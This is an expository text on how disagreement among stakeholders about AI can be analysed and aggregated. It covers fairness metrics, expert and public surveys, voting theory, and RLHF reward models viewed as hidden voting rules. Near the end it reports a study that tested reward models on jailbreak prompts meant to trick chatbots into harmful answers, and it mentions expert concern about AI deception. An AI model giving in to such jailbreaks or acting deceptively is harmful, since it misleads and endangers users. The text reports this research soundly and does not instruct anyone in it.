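The last option harms 120 reliable borrowers in B without helping anyone in A, so few people would choose it. The middle option spares 75 reliable borrowers in A but leads to 300 more defaults. The bank could implement it by lending to three-quarters of the 500 flagged applicants in A, chosen by lottery. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to this kind of solution in criminal justice, because a court that equalises false positive rates by making its predictions worse for one group detains defendants who are unlucky rather than the most dangerous.

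A bank could instead set a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which a given score means the same probability in both groups. With a shared cut-off of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and makes the false negative rates nearly equal too. But if the scores predicted loan defaults, a bank would refuse an applicant with a 40% risk of default in the second group and accept one with the same risk in the first. By Chouldechova's equation, the PPV in the second group would fall to about 54%, against 73% in the first.

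Philosophers disagree about which kind of equality matters for fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates. It also notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. Anyone who insists on equal false positive rates therefore has to specify which groups they apply to, and could face a larger conflict for sex than for race.

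Stakeholders have disagreed about whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, is fair. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating, and concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, its developer, replied that defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. When reoffending rates differ that much, a tool that is fair by the developer's measure cannot also have equal error rates for both groups. Both sides had the numbers right, so more data could not have settled the dispute.

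Facts still matter, because the base rates are open to question. If people in group A default more often because lenders charge them higher interest, better loan terms could narrow the gap in default rates and reduce the conflict. More accurate predictions would also reduce it. Until then, the parties must choose which equality to give up, and their interests are likely to influence the choice, since the bank loses money on extra defaults and wrongful refusals harm reliable borrowers in A.

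### Experts and the public

Researchers mostly use surveys to measure how common disagreement is. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts, about two-thirds of them from Germany, and about 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in the abstract, 1,100 in the methods and tables). Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time on how likely the scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The ratings below run from −100 to +100.

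| | Experts, all scenarios | Public, all scenarios | Experts, AI decides on important loans | Public, AI decides on important loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | 68.1 | 35.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | 29.0 | 42.1 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | 21.2 | −13.4 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 | −17.4 | −32.9 |

The experts saw more benefit and less risk than the public, although they too rated the scenarios slightly negatively overall. The gap was especially wide for AI that decides on medical treatments, which experts rated at 38.5 and the public at −15.1. But experts rated misuse by criminals more negatively than the public did, at −92.1 compared with −66.1.

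The two groups broadly agreed on which scenarios were better than others. Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between their average ratings was 0.86 for overall value and 0.73 for likelihood, where 1 is the maximum. A correlation can be high even when one group is consistently more pessimistic, because it doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit. On the scale above, their results amount to these formulas:

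Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does, but this difference explains little of the gap in overall value. The groups differed mainly because they saw different risks and benefits. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives about −20, almost exactly the public's own result. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives about 0, slightly above the experts' own −4. The difference in weights also depends on the method. When they compared scenarios instead of people, the weight on risk was nearly the same in both groups, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public.

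The gap may not be about facts. A rating of personal risk combines how likely a harm is with how much the person would mind it. "Useful" doesn't specify who benefits, and a loan program may be useful to a bank but useless to the people it refuses. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may adjust one judgement to fit the other because mixed feelings are uncomfortable. Someone who dislikes automated lending might then call it both risky and useless, and the ratings would result from the dislike rather than explain it.

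Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts separately about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation. To find the experts, they emailed 8,000 people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. About 1.5% took part, and those who did may hold unusual views.

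Voters considered the risks both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the difference was larger for damage. But the two groups ranked the risks in a broadly similar order. Both thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. The main exception was deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, which voters ranked higher than experts did.

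Agreement about rankings is enough for some decisions. If voters and experts had to divide a fixed safety budget, they might fund similar projects first. The overall level of concern matters more for deciding whether to build the technology, or how fast. The policy answers fit this pattern. More than half of each group wanted international bodies, treaties or non-governmental organisations to manage the risks, and only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. But voters were much more likely than experts to want AI development to slow down or pause.

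Gruetzemacher and colleagues cannot tell whether voters exaggerate the risks or experts play them down. They note that experts may have an incentive to play down risks they are helping to create. Slower development would hurt many researchers more than it would hurt most voters, so conflicting interests could produce a gap between the two groups that looks like a disagreement about facts.

### Disagreement among experts

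The experts in both surveys mostly study or build AI. Specialists in AI's risks are a separate group, and they can be very worried. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 of these specialists from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

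The experts assessed 24 risks, each person rating only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments took no additional precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest average, at 21.5%. That average fell to about 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

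Individual views varied widely around these averages. Saeri and colleagues report that typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, but individuals disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinions. The ranking of the risks is also less certain than it looks, because the average severity of the top five differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

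Experts may disagree even when they give identical answers. Two experts who each give power centralisation a 15% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of different harms, one of a financial crash and the other of a dictatorship. The experts also had trouble with a question about the welfare of AI systems. Some rated responsibility for harm suffered by AI systems, and others rated responsibility for harm suffered by humans.

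A Delphi study could show which disagreements fade when experts exchange reasons. But the paper does not report how far ratings moved between rounds, so it does not show how much of the final agreement came from the exchange. Even those figures would be harder to interpret because the survey filled in people's previous answers for them, which made keeping an answer easier than changing it. About a fifth of the experts also did not complete all three rounds. If the dissenters were more likely to leave, views would seem to converge even if nobody had changed their mind.

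Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable seven types of actor are to each risk and how responsible each is for dealing with it. They counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. Experts agreed most at the extremes. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the rule itself, because when the median is the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have chosen it, which nearly satisfies the 60% condition.

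| Actor | Typical vulnerability (1 to 5) | Typical responsibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4–5 | Moderate at most |
| People whom AI affects indirectly | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised | 4–5 |

The experts saw users and bystanders as the most exposed, and developers and governments as the most responsible for protecting them. This gap is normal in risky industries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that airline passengers depend on engineers and regulators in the same way. The gap becomes a conflict of interests when a developer pays for precautions that mainly protect other people. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to make those who can prevent the harm bear some of its cost. Liability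 also compensates victims, though too late for those who have died.

These are experts' judgements about other people. Members of the public were not asked whether they felt vulnerable or whom they would hold responsible. Some might have claimed more responsibility, along with more power.

According to Saeri and colleagues, disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. For example, better data cannot determine whether a cloud company should answer for harm that its customers' AI systems cause. But disagreement about responsibility can also be factual, because the study's definition combined who should act with who can act and who contributes to the harm. Two experts may rate a cloud company's responsibility differently because they hold different moral views, or because one knows more about what the company can monitor.

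### Different beliefs or different values

Asking people for their arguments as well as their ratings makes it easier to separate beliefs from values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American show about science and technology. They used several language models to break each guest's arguments into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models also supplied premises that speakers seemed to assume without stating.

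The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for incompatible premises. Koçak and colleagues distinguish root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another disagreement. The table gives the average composition of the root disagreements in three debates, but the last figure in the bottom row covers all disagreements.

| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Value judgements |
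|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Human relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

In the debates about existential risk and jobs, most of the disagreement concerned what AI will do and how. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Research and experience could reduce this disagreement if they come soon enough.

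Values and definitions were more prominent in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argues that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements, but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is what people want from a relationship, and a larger trial would not resolve that doubt. This was the smallest of the three debates, however, and although it had more value disagreements than the speakers' premises would predict, the difference was not statistically significant.

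Some disputes are about both facts and values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will adjust by itself, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether people harmed by a change that is good on average should get urgent help. Evidence might settle the causal questions without settling the one about help.

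One objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say will undercount value disagreements. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the value premises it found were unstated. They also cite a separate project in which AI optimists and pessimists discussed their differences for months and still disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The second reply is stronger, because the first relies on a language model's guesses about missing premises. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this tested how well the models had summarised the arguments, not whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly.

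Two other limits matter more for a multi-stakeholder process. The guests on a technology podcast are mostly researchers, entrepreneurs and commentators. They have less reason to argue about who should pay for a wrongful suspension than claimants who could be left unable to pay their rent. Also, none of the five types of premise covers people's interests. People rarely argue in public that a policy is wrong because it would cost them money, so such motives would be hard to find in public arguments even if they were common.

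People who agree that an outcome is terrible can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on a 1% chance of extinction and still differ about whether the benefits of AI justified that risk. The finding that their dispute is about causes and forecasts therefore describes their current arguments, and they could turn out to disagree about values once they agreed on the facts.

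### What ratings cannot show

A rating shows how a person feels about a proposal as it stands, but not what would make them accept it. Suppose two applicants both give the bank's loan program 2 out of 5 for fairness. The first would accept it if a human reviewed every refusal within a week. The second believes that no bank should judge people by the records of others like them, and would reject the program whatever safeguards were added. Their ratings are the same, but the bank could reach a compromise with only the first.

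Ratings also don't show how much people care. Someone who has never needed a loan and someone about to lose a house may both choose "very risky", but only the second would give up a day's pay to attend a hearing about it. A low score doesn't show why someone gave it either, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not capture people's motives. If a bank responds to a low score by explaining its program better, it will help people who misunderstood the program but will probably irritate those who understood it and objected.

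Asking separate questions about a proposal can help show why stakeholders disagree. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round Delphi study designed to expose disagreement among 29 European AI experts. The experts rated the feasibility and desirability of proposals separately and were invited to explain their answers. A single question about support would have combined two kinds of objection. A low feasibility score is a forecast, which evidence might change, whereas a low desirability score may reflect a value or an interest.

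An organiser has to offer people specific options to learn whether they would compromise. The bank could ask applicants to choose between a program with equal false positive rates and higher interest for everyone, and one with unequal false positive rates, lower interest and a quick appeal. Their choices would show which losses they would accept for which gains. The bank could use simulated stakeholders to help draft the options, but it would need real applicants to choose between them.

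Even real people's answers are only a rough guide to what they would accept in a negotiation. A survey choice has no consequences for the participant, and in a negotiation each side has a reason to hide the least it would settle for. Survey participants also speak only for themselves. If 70% of applicants preferred the program with the quick appeal, a consumer association could still reject it, and so could the applicants who had been refused.

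## Voting, averaging and the limits of combining judgements

Surveys and negotiations can show what people want, but someone still has to turn their answers into one decision. Suppose an AI company has trained a powerful model and asks three groups of equal size whether to release it for anyone to download, restrict it to vetted customers, or withhold it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
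|---|---|---|---|
| Independent developers | Release | Restrict | Withhold |
| Security officials | Restrict | Withhold | Release |
| Civil liberties groups | Withhold | Release | Restrict |

The developers want as much access as possible. The officials trust vetted customers but fear a public release. The civil liberties groups think the model is too dangerous for anyone to have, but they would rather everyone had it than only governments and large companies.

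Two of the three groups prefer release to restriction, two prefer restriction to withholding, and two prefer withholding to release. Whatever the company does, two-thirds of the participants would prefer another option. The majority's preferences are circular even though each group ranks the options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785.

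If the company holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between release and restriction, release wins and then loses to withholding. Starting with restriction against withholding leads to release, and starting with withholding against release leads to restriction. A chair who knows the groups' rankings can therefore get any of the three outcomes from votes that look fair.

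### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule might have to meet.

| Condition | What it demands | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any rankings that people might submit | One that accepts only rankings of a certain shape |
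| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority votes between pairs of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result | One that always puts release first |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's preferences always prevail | One that copies the chair's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two | One that gives points for each place in a ranking |

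Arrow proved that no rule that uses only rankings meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The company therefore cannot be sure, before anyone votes, that the result of such a rule will satisfy every condition.

Ordinary majority voting meets all five conditions when there are only two options. With more options, a group can still avoid dictatorship by giving up one of the other conditions, and the theorem does not imply that every vote will produce a cycle.

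Dropping some conditions causes more problems than dropping others. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that allow inconsistent ties, where the result can rank A level with B and B level with C but still put A above C. Under such rules, the other conditions give every member of some group a veto. If that group includes everyone, the rule in effect requires consensus and cannot settle any question on which people disagree.

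Most practical voting rules give up independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules. In their example, 23 people rank three options. With the company's options in place of their letters, the rankings are:

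| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Release | Restrict | Withhold |
| 4 | Release | Withhold | Restrict |
| 9 | Restrict | Withhold | Release |
| 4 | Withhold | Release | Restrict |
| 2 | Withhold | Restrict | Release |

There is a majority cycle here too, and three well-known rules produce three different winners.

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Withholding wins with 25 points, ahead of restriction with 24 and release with 20.
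- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is withholding, and passes those votes to each person's next choice. Release then beats restriction by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs resolves the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, the 12 to 11 for release over restriction. This puts restriction first.

Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the rankings is also choosing the winner, so the company should fix the rule beforehand.

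Participants can still try to influence the result by lying. Under the Borda count, if two of the nine people who favour restriction pretend to rank withholding last, withholding drops to 23 points, release rises to 22, and restriction wins with 24. If all nine do the same, release, the outcome they like least, wins with 29 points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have replied to complaints about such tactics that his scheme was for honest people.

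### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Groups also combine judgements about whether something is true. Suppose the benefits agency's risk panel has three assessors and calls a risk "high" only if the harm is both serious and likely.

| | Serious? | Likely? | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second assessor | Yes | No | No |
| Third assessor | No | Yes | No |
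| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel has decided by majority that the harm is serious, that it is likely, and that the risk is not high. No assessor holds this contradictory set of views. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and prove that it also affects methods other than majority voting.

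List and Pettit's theorem concerns rules that combine people's yes-or-no judgements on connected claims into one set of judgements for the group. They ask such a rule to accept any consistent set of individual judgements, to treat all members equally, and to treat all claims alike, so that the same pattern of votes always gets the same verdict. They show that no rule can meet these conditions and also guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

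The panel therefore has to give something up. It could replace majority voting with a supermajority rule. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k claims will avoid contradictions if it requires support from more than (k − 1)/k of its members. With three claims, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so all three assessors would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any claim, so the panel would reach no verdict and the agency would need a default.

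More often, a group chooses between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. If the assessors vote on "serious" and "likely" and derive the conclusion from those votes, they find that the risk is high and the agency must add safeguards. If they vote only on "high risk", they find that the risk is not high.

Voting on premises produces reasons that support the decision, which helps if the agency has to explain itself to a claimant or a court. It also suits a panel whose members know about different things, since engineers may be better judges of likelihood and claimants of severity. But it can produce a decision that nobody supports. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.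 Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise is accepted by the other two, so a vote on the premises would approve it.

Premise voting also rewards strategic voting. The second assessor, who thinks the risk is not high, could falsely vote that the harm is not serious. That premise would then fail, and the panel would conclude that the risk is not high. People may also disagree about which claims are the premises. A risk panel that has to publish its reasons should probably vote on premises, but it should agree in advance which claims those are. If a majority disagrees with the resulting conclusion, the panel should treat that as a reason to discuss the case again.

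Averaging numbers leads to a similar problem. Suppose one assessor gives a harm a probability of 0.02 and a severity of 5, while another gives it a probability of 0.10 and a severity of 1. Both arrive at an expected harm of 0.10. If the agency averages the probabilities and the severities before multiplying them, it gets 0.06 × 3 = 0.18. If its tolerance is 0.15, it would have to act on a risk that both assessors consider acceptable.

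### Preference training as a hidden vote

Developers of language models combine human judgements on a much larger scale, usually without calling it a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, a program that scores answers, learns to predict these choices. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

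The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and predicts that a person will choose answer a over answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Under this formula, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%. This reasonably describes one person who sometimes makes mistakes, but when a developer pools many people's choices, the formula treats their disagreements as mistakes too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces.

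Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this hidden vote is a Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, answers that win more often end up with higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

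If the 23 people above compared every pair of options, withholding would win 25 of its 46 comparisons, restriction 24 and release 20. A reward model trained on their choices would therefore rank withholding first, even though most of them prefer restriction to withholding. Perhaps without knowing it, the developer would have chosen the Borda count over instant runoff and ranked pairs.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. This can be a sensible compromise, but critics object that it rewards blandness. Many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, so answers are ranked instead by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the 23-person example, each option wins one contest, so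 all three tie.

The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the company adds a second version of release with a slightly worse licence, and all 23 people rank it just below the original. Release now wins 43 comparisons, withholding 40, restriction 35 and the copy 20. Release moves from last to first although nobody changed their mind about the original options. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

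Real reward models can override even unanimous preferences. They cannot give every possible answer its own score, so they score features that answers share, and changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues about simple reward models that add up weighted features. It shows that training can sometimes score an answer above one that everyone prefers, because this fits the rest of the data better. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues responded by adapting a voting rule to such models so that it keeps these guarantees.

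In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. This overstates the theorem, which allows many democratic rules as long as each violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. In its ideal form, RLHF violates only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But Mishra is right that two companies could hire annotators with identical views and still produce different models because they combined those views differently.

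Mishra therefore wants companies to publish their voting rule in the model card, a document describing a model and its limits. They would also need to disclose how they chose the answers to compare and whom they asked. Near-copies of an answer can change the winner, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors does not follow society's preferences. Disclosure would let outsiders check the count, but it would not settle whether a fair count gives the losers a reason to accept the result.

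Conitzer and colleagues note that training a model on written principles still requires someone to decide who contributes to them and how to combine the contributors' views.

### Strength of preference

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose a change to a chatbot makes 60 people better off by 1 unit each and 40 people worse off by 10 units each. If everyone votes for what is better for them, the change wins by 60 to 40, even though its net value is 60 × 1 − 40 × 10 = −340.

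In a similar example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants in the United States on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These wealthier customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

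More data of the same kind would not help. The 60-to-40 result would be the same if the 40 people lost only 0.1 units each, even though the change would then be worth +56. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the option they prefer, even unlimited comparisons cannot reliably show which option has the higher average value.

People's mistakes provide some of the missing information about the size of their gains and losses. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The 60% who gain 1 unit from the change choose it about 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 units almost never do. The change then wins only about 44% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.73), so the majority of choices gives the right answer. If the people who gain made fewer mistakes and chose the change 99% of the time, it would win about 59% of comparisons, and most choices would again favour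 the harmful change.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much value can be lost this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people could get only a third of what was possible. They put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how consistently people choose what they prefer. The table gives their results for large β.

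| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Some loss is therefore unavoidable. At β = 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the best one more than 99% of the time. The lower bound given by Gölz and colleagues is then about 2.53, so no method using one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable value.

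These worst cases do not show how much value today's chatbots lose, and they assume that one person's 0.5 is worth as much as another's. But the comparison between methods matters in practice, because developers do keep models close to their earlier behaviour, and RLHF has no good guarantee under that constraint.

### Lotteries and proportional shares

A reward model gives each answer a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a model fails to represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain a cycle, and that cycles arise under mild conditions. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cyclic preferences in human data. Nash learning does not need a single score for each answer. The developer trains the model by playing it against versions of itself, with human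 preferences determining which answer wins. The goal is a mix of answers that no other mix can beat on average.

In its simplest form, this amounts to an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. For the three equal groups at the start, it gives each option a one-third chance. For the 23 people, it gives restriction a 7 in 11 chance, release 3 in 11, and withholding, the Borda winner, only 1 in 11.

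*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that the rule suits language models because it needs only pairwise comparisons and handles cycles in a principled way. A chatbot answers the same question many times, so it can give each answer in proportion to its probability in the lottery. But few people would want to draw lots over whether to release a model, which a company does once and can't undo. Even a chatbot might do better to show several answers together, which Conitzer and colleagues suggest as a way to represent a range of views.

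Maximal lotteries also do little for minorities. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the 60-to-40 example with consistent voters, it would choose the harmful change every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that uses comparison data to estimate the sizes of groups with different preferences, then gives each group's view a proportional share of the model's answers. Developers can adjust the balance between proportionality and always choosing the majority's favourite. A fully proportional model would make the harmful change 60% of the time, with an expected value of −204, which is better than the −340 from always making the change but worse than never making it.

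A good average can hide poor results for particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. A developer could run a separate lottery for every combination of groups, such as older rural women, but ten overlapping groups have up to 1,024 combinations, with little data for many of them. The paper looks for a single method that protects all the chosen groups at once. Like reserved seats on a panel, such a method helps only the groups that somebody has thought of. Some public consultations instead use group-aware consensus scores, which favour statements supported across opinion groups.

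### Restricted preferences

Arrow required a rule to work for all possible rankings, but real preferences may have a pattern that makes cycles impossible. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a ranking if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

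The company's options of release, restriction and withholding seem to lie on a line from open to closed. The developers' and officials' rankings fit this pattern, but the civil liberties groups' ranking does not, because they prefer both ends to the middle. If the civil liberties groups ranked restriction second, it would beat both release and withholding by two stakeholder groups to one, and the cycle would disappear.

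Deliberation might produce this change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes makes people's preferences more structured, even when they still disagree about the best option. But the civil liberties groups ranked the options as they did because they cared about both how dangerous the model was and who would control it, and two concerns do not generally fit on one line. Discussion could remove the cycle for a good reason, by persuading them that vetted access would not concentrate power. The cycle would also disappear if the chair asked everyone to rate how open the model should be from 1 to 10, but only because that question leaves out their second concern.

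### Scores instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem covers rankings, so another reply is to collect scores or grades instead. People could grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the company could choose the option with the highest median grade (the middle grade when all its grades are listed in order). With an odd number of people, this rule satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grades create possibilities his framework had left out.

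Median grades, however, do not solve the problem of intensity. If 60 people call a change good and 40 call it terrible, the median is still good. The grades also have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If each person may have a very different idea of "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

Adding up numerical scores does take intensity into account, but the economist Amartya Sen showed that the scores must also be comparable between people. In the 60-to-40 example, suppose the 40 people use larger numbers, so that their loss of 10 equals a loss of 1 on the others' scale. The net value is then 60 − 40 = +20 instead of −340. Arrow doubted that it made sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's at all.

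This objection is weaker when the differences are large. The change does more harm than good as long as each loss is more than 1.5 times as large as each gain, and people can judge that missing out on a college grant is worse than reading an irrelevant sentence about one without an exact common scale. When gains and losses are closer in size, exaggerated scores could change the result, as on the benefits agency's risk panel.

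Developers can also learn how strongly people hold their preferences without asking for scores. If each annotator makes one comparison, an indifferent population and one split evenly between two passionate camps both produce a 50–50 result. If each annotator instead judges the same pair twice, on separate occasions, indifferent people will often switch, while passionate ones will repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The developer must keep each person's answers together instead of pooling everyone's.

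Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement in data that did not record it. They trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Half of the data came from annotators who chose the more helpful answer and half from annotators who chose the less harmful one, but nothing in the training data showed which was which. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. One of the new models did so in 32% of cases when the researchers used its average score, but in only 13% when they used the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy in recognising helpful answers was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Predicting a range revealed the disagreement, but the improvement on jailbreaks came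 from the researchers' decision to favour caution.

### Several models instead of one

If no single model can satisfy everyone, a company could offer several. Mishra recommends models for particular groups and tasks instead of one for all users. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a way to build them without first sorting people into groups. The method trains a small set of reward models that split in the same proportions as the annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with about 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. Each reward model is then used to train a chatbot with a coherent point of view.

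Fitting a model to each user works well for matters that affect only that user, such as how formal a chatbot sounds or whether it tells crude jokes. But Halpern and colleagues mention that it may reinforce what the user already believes.

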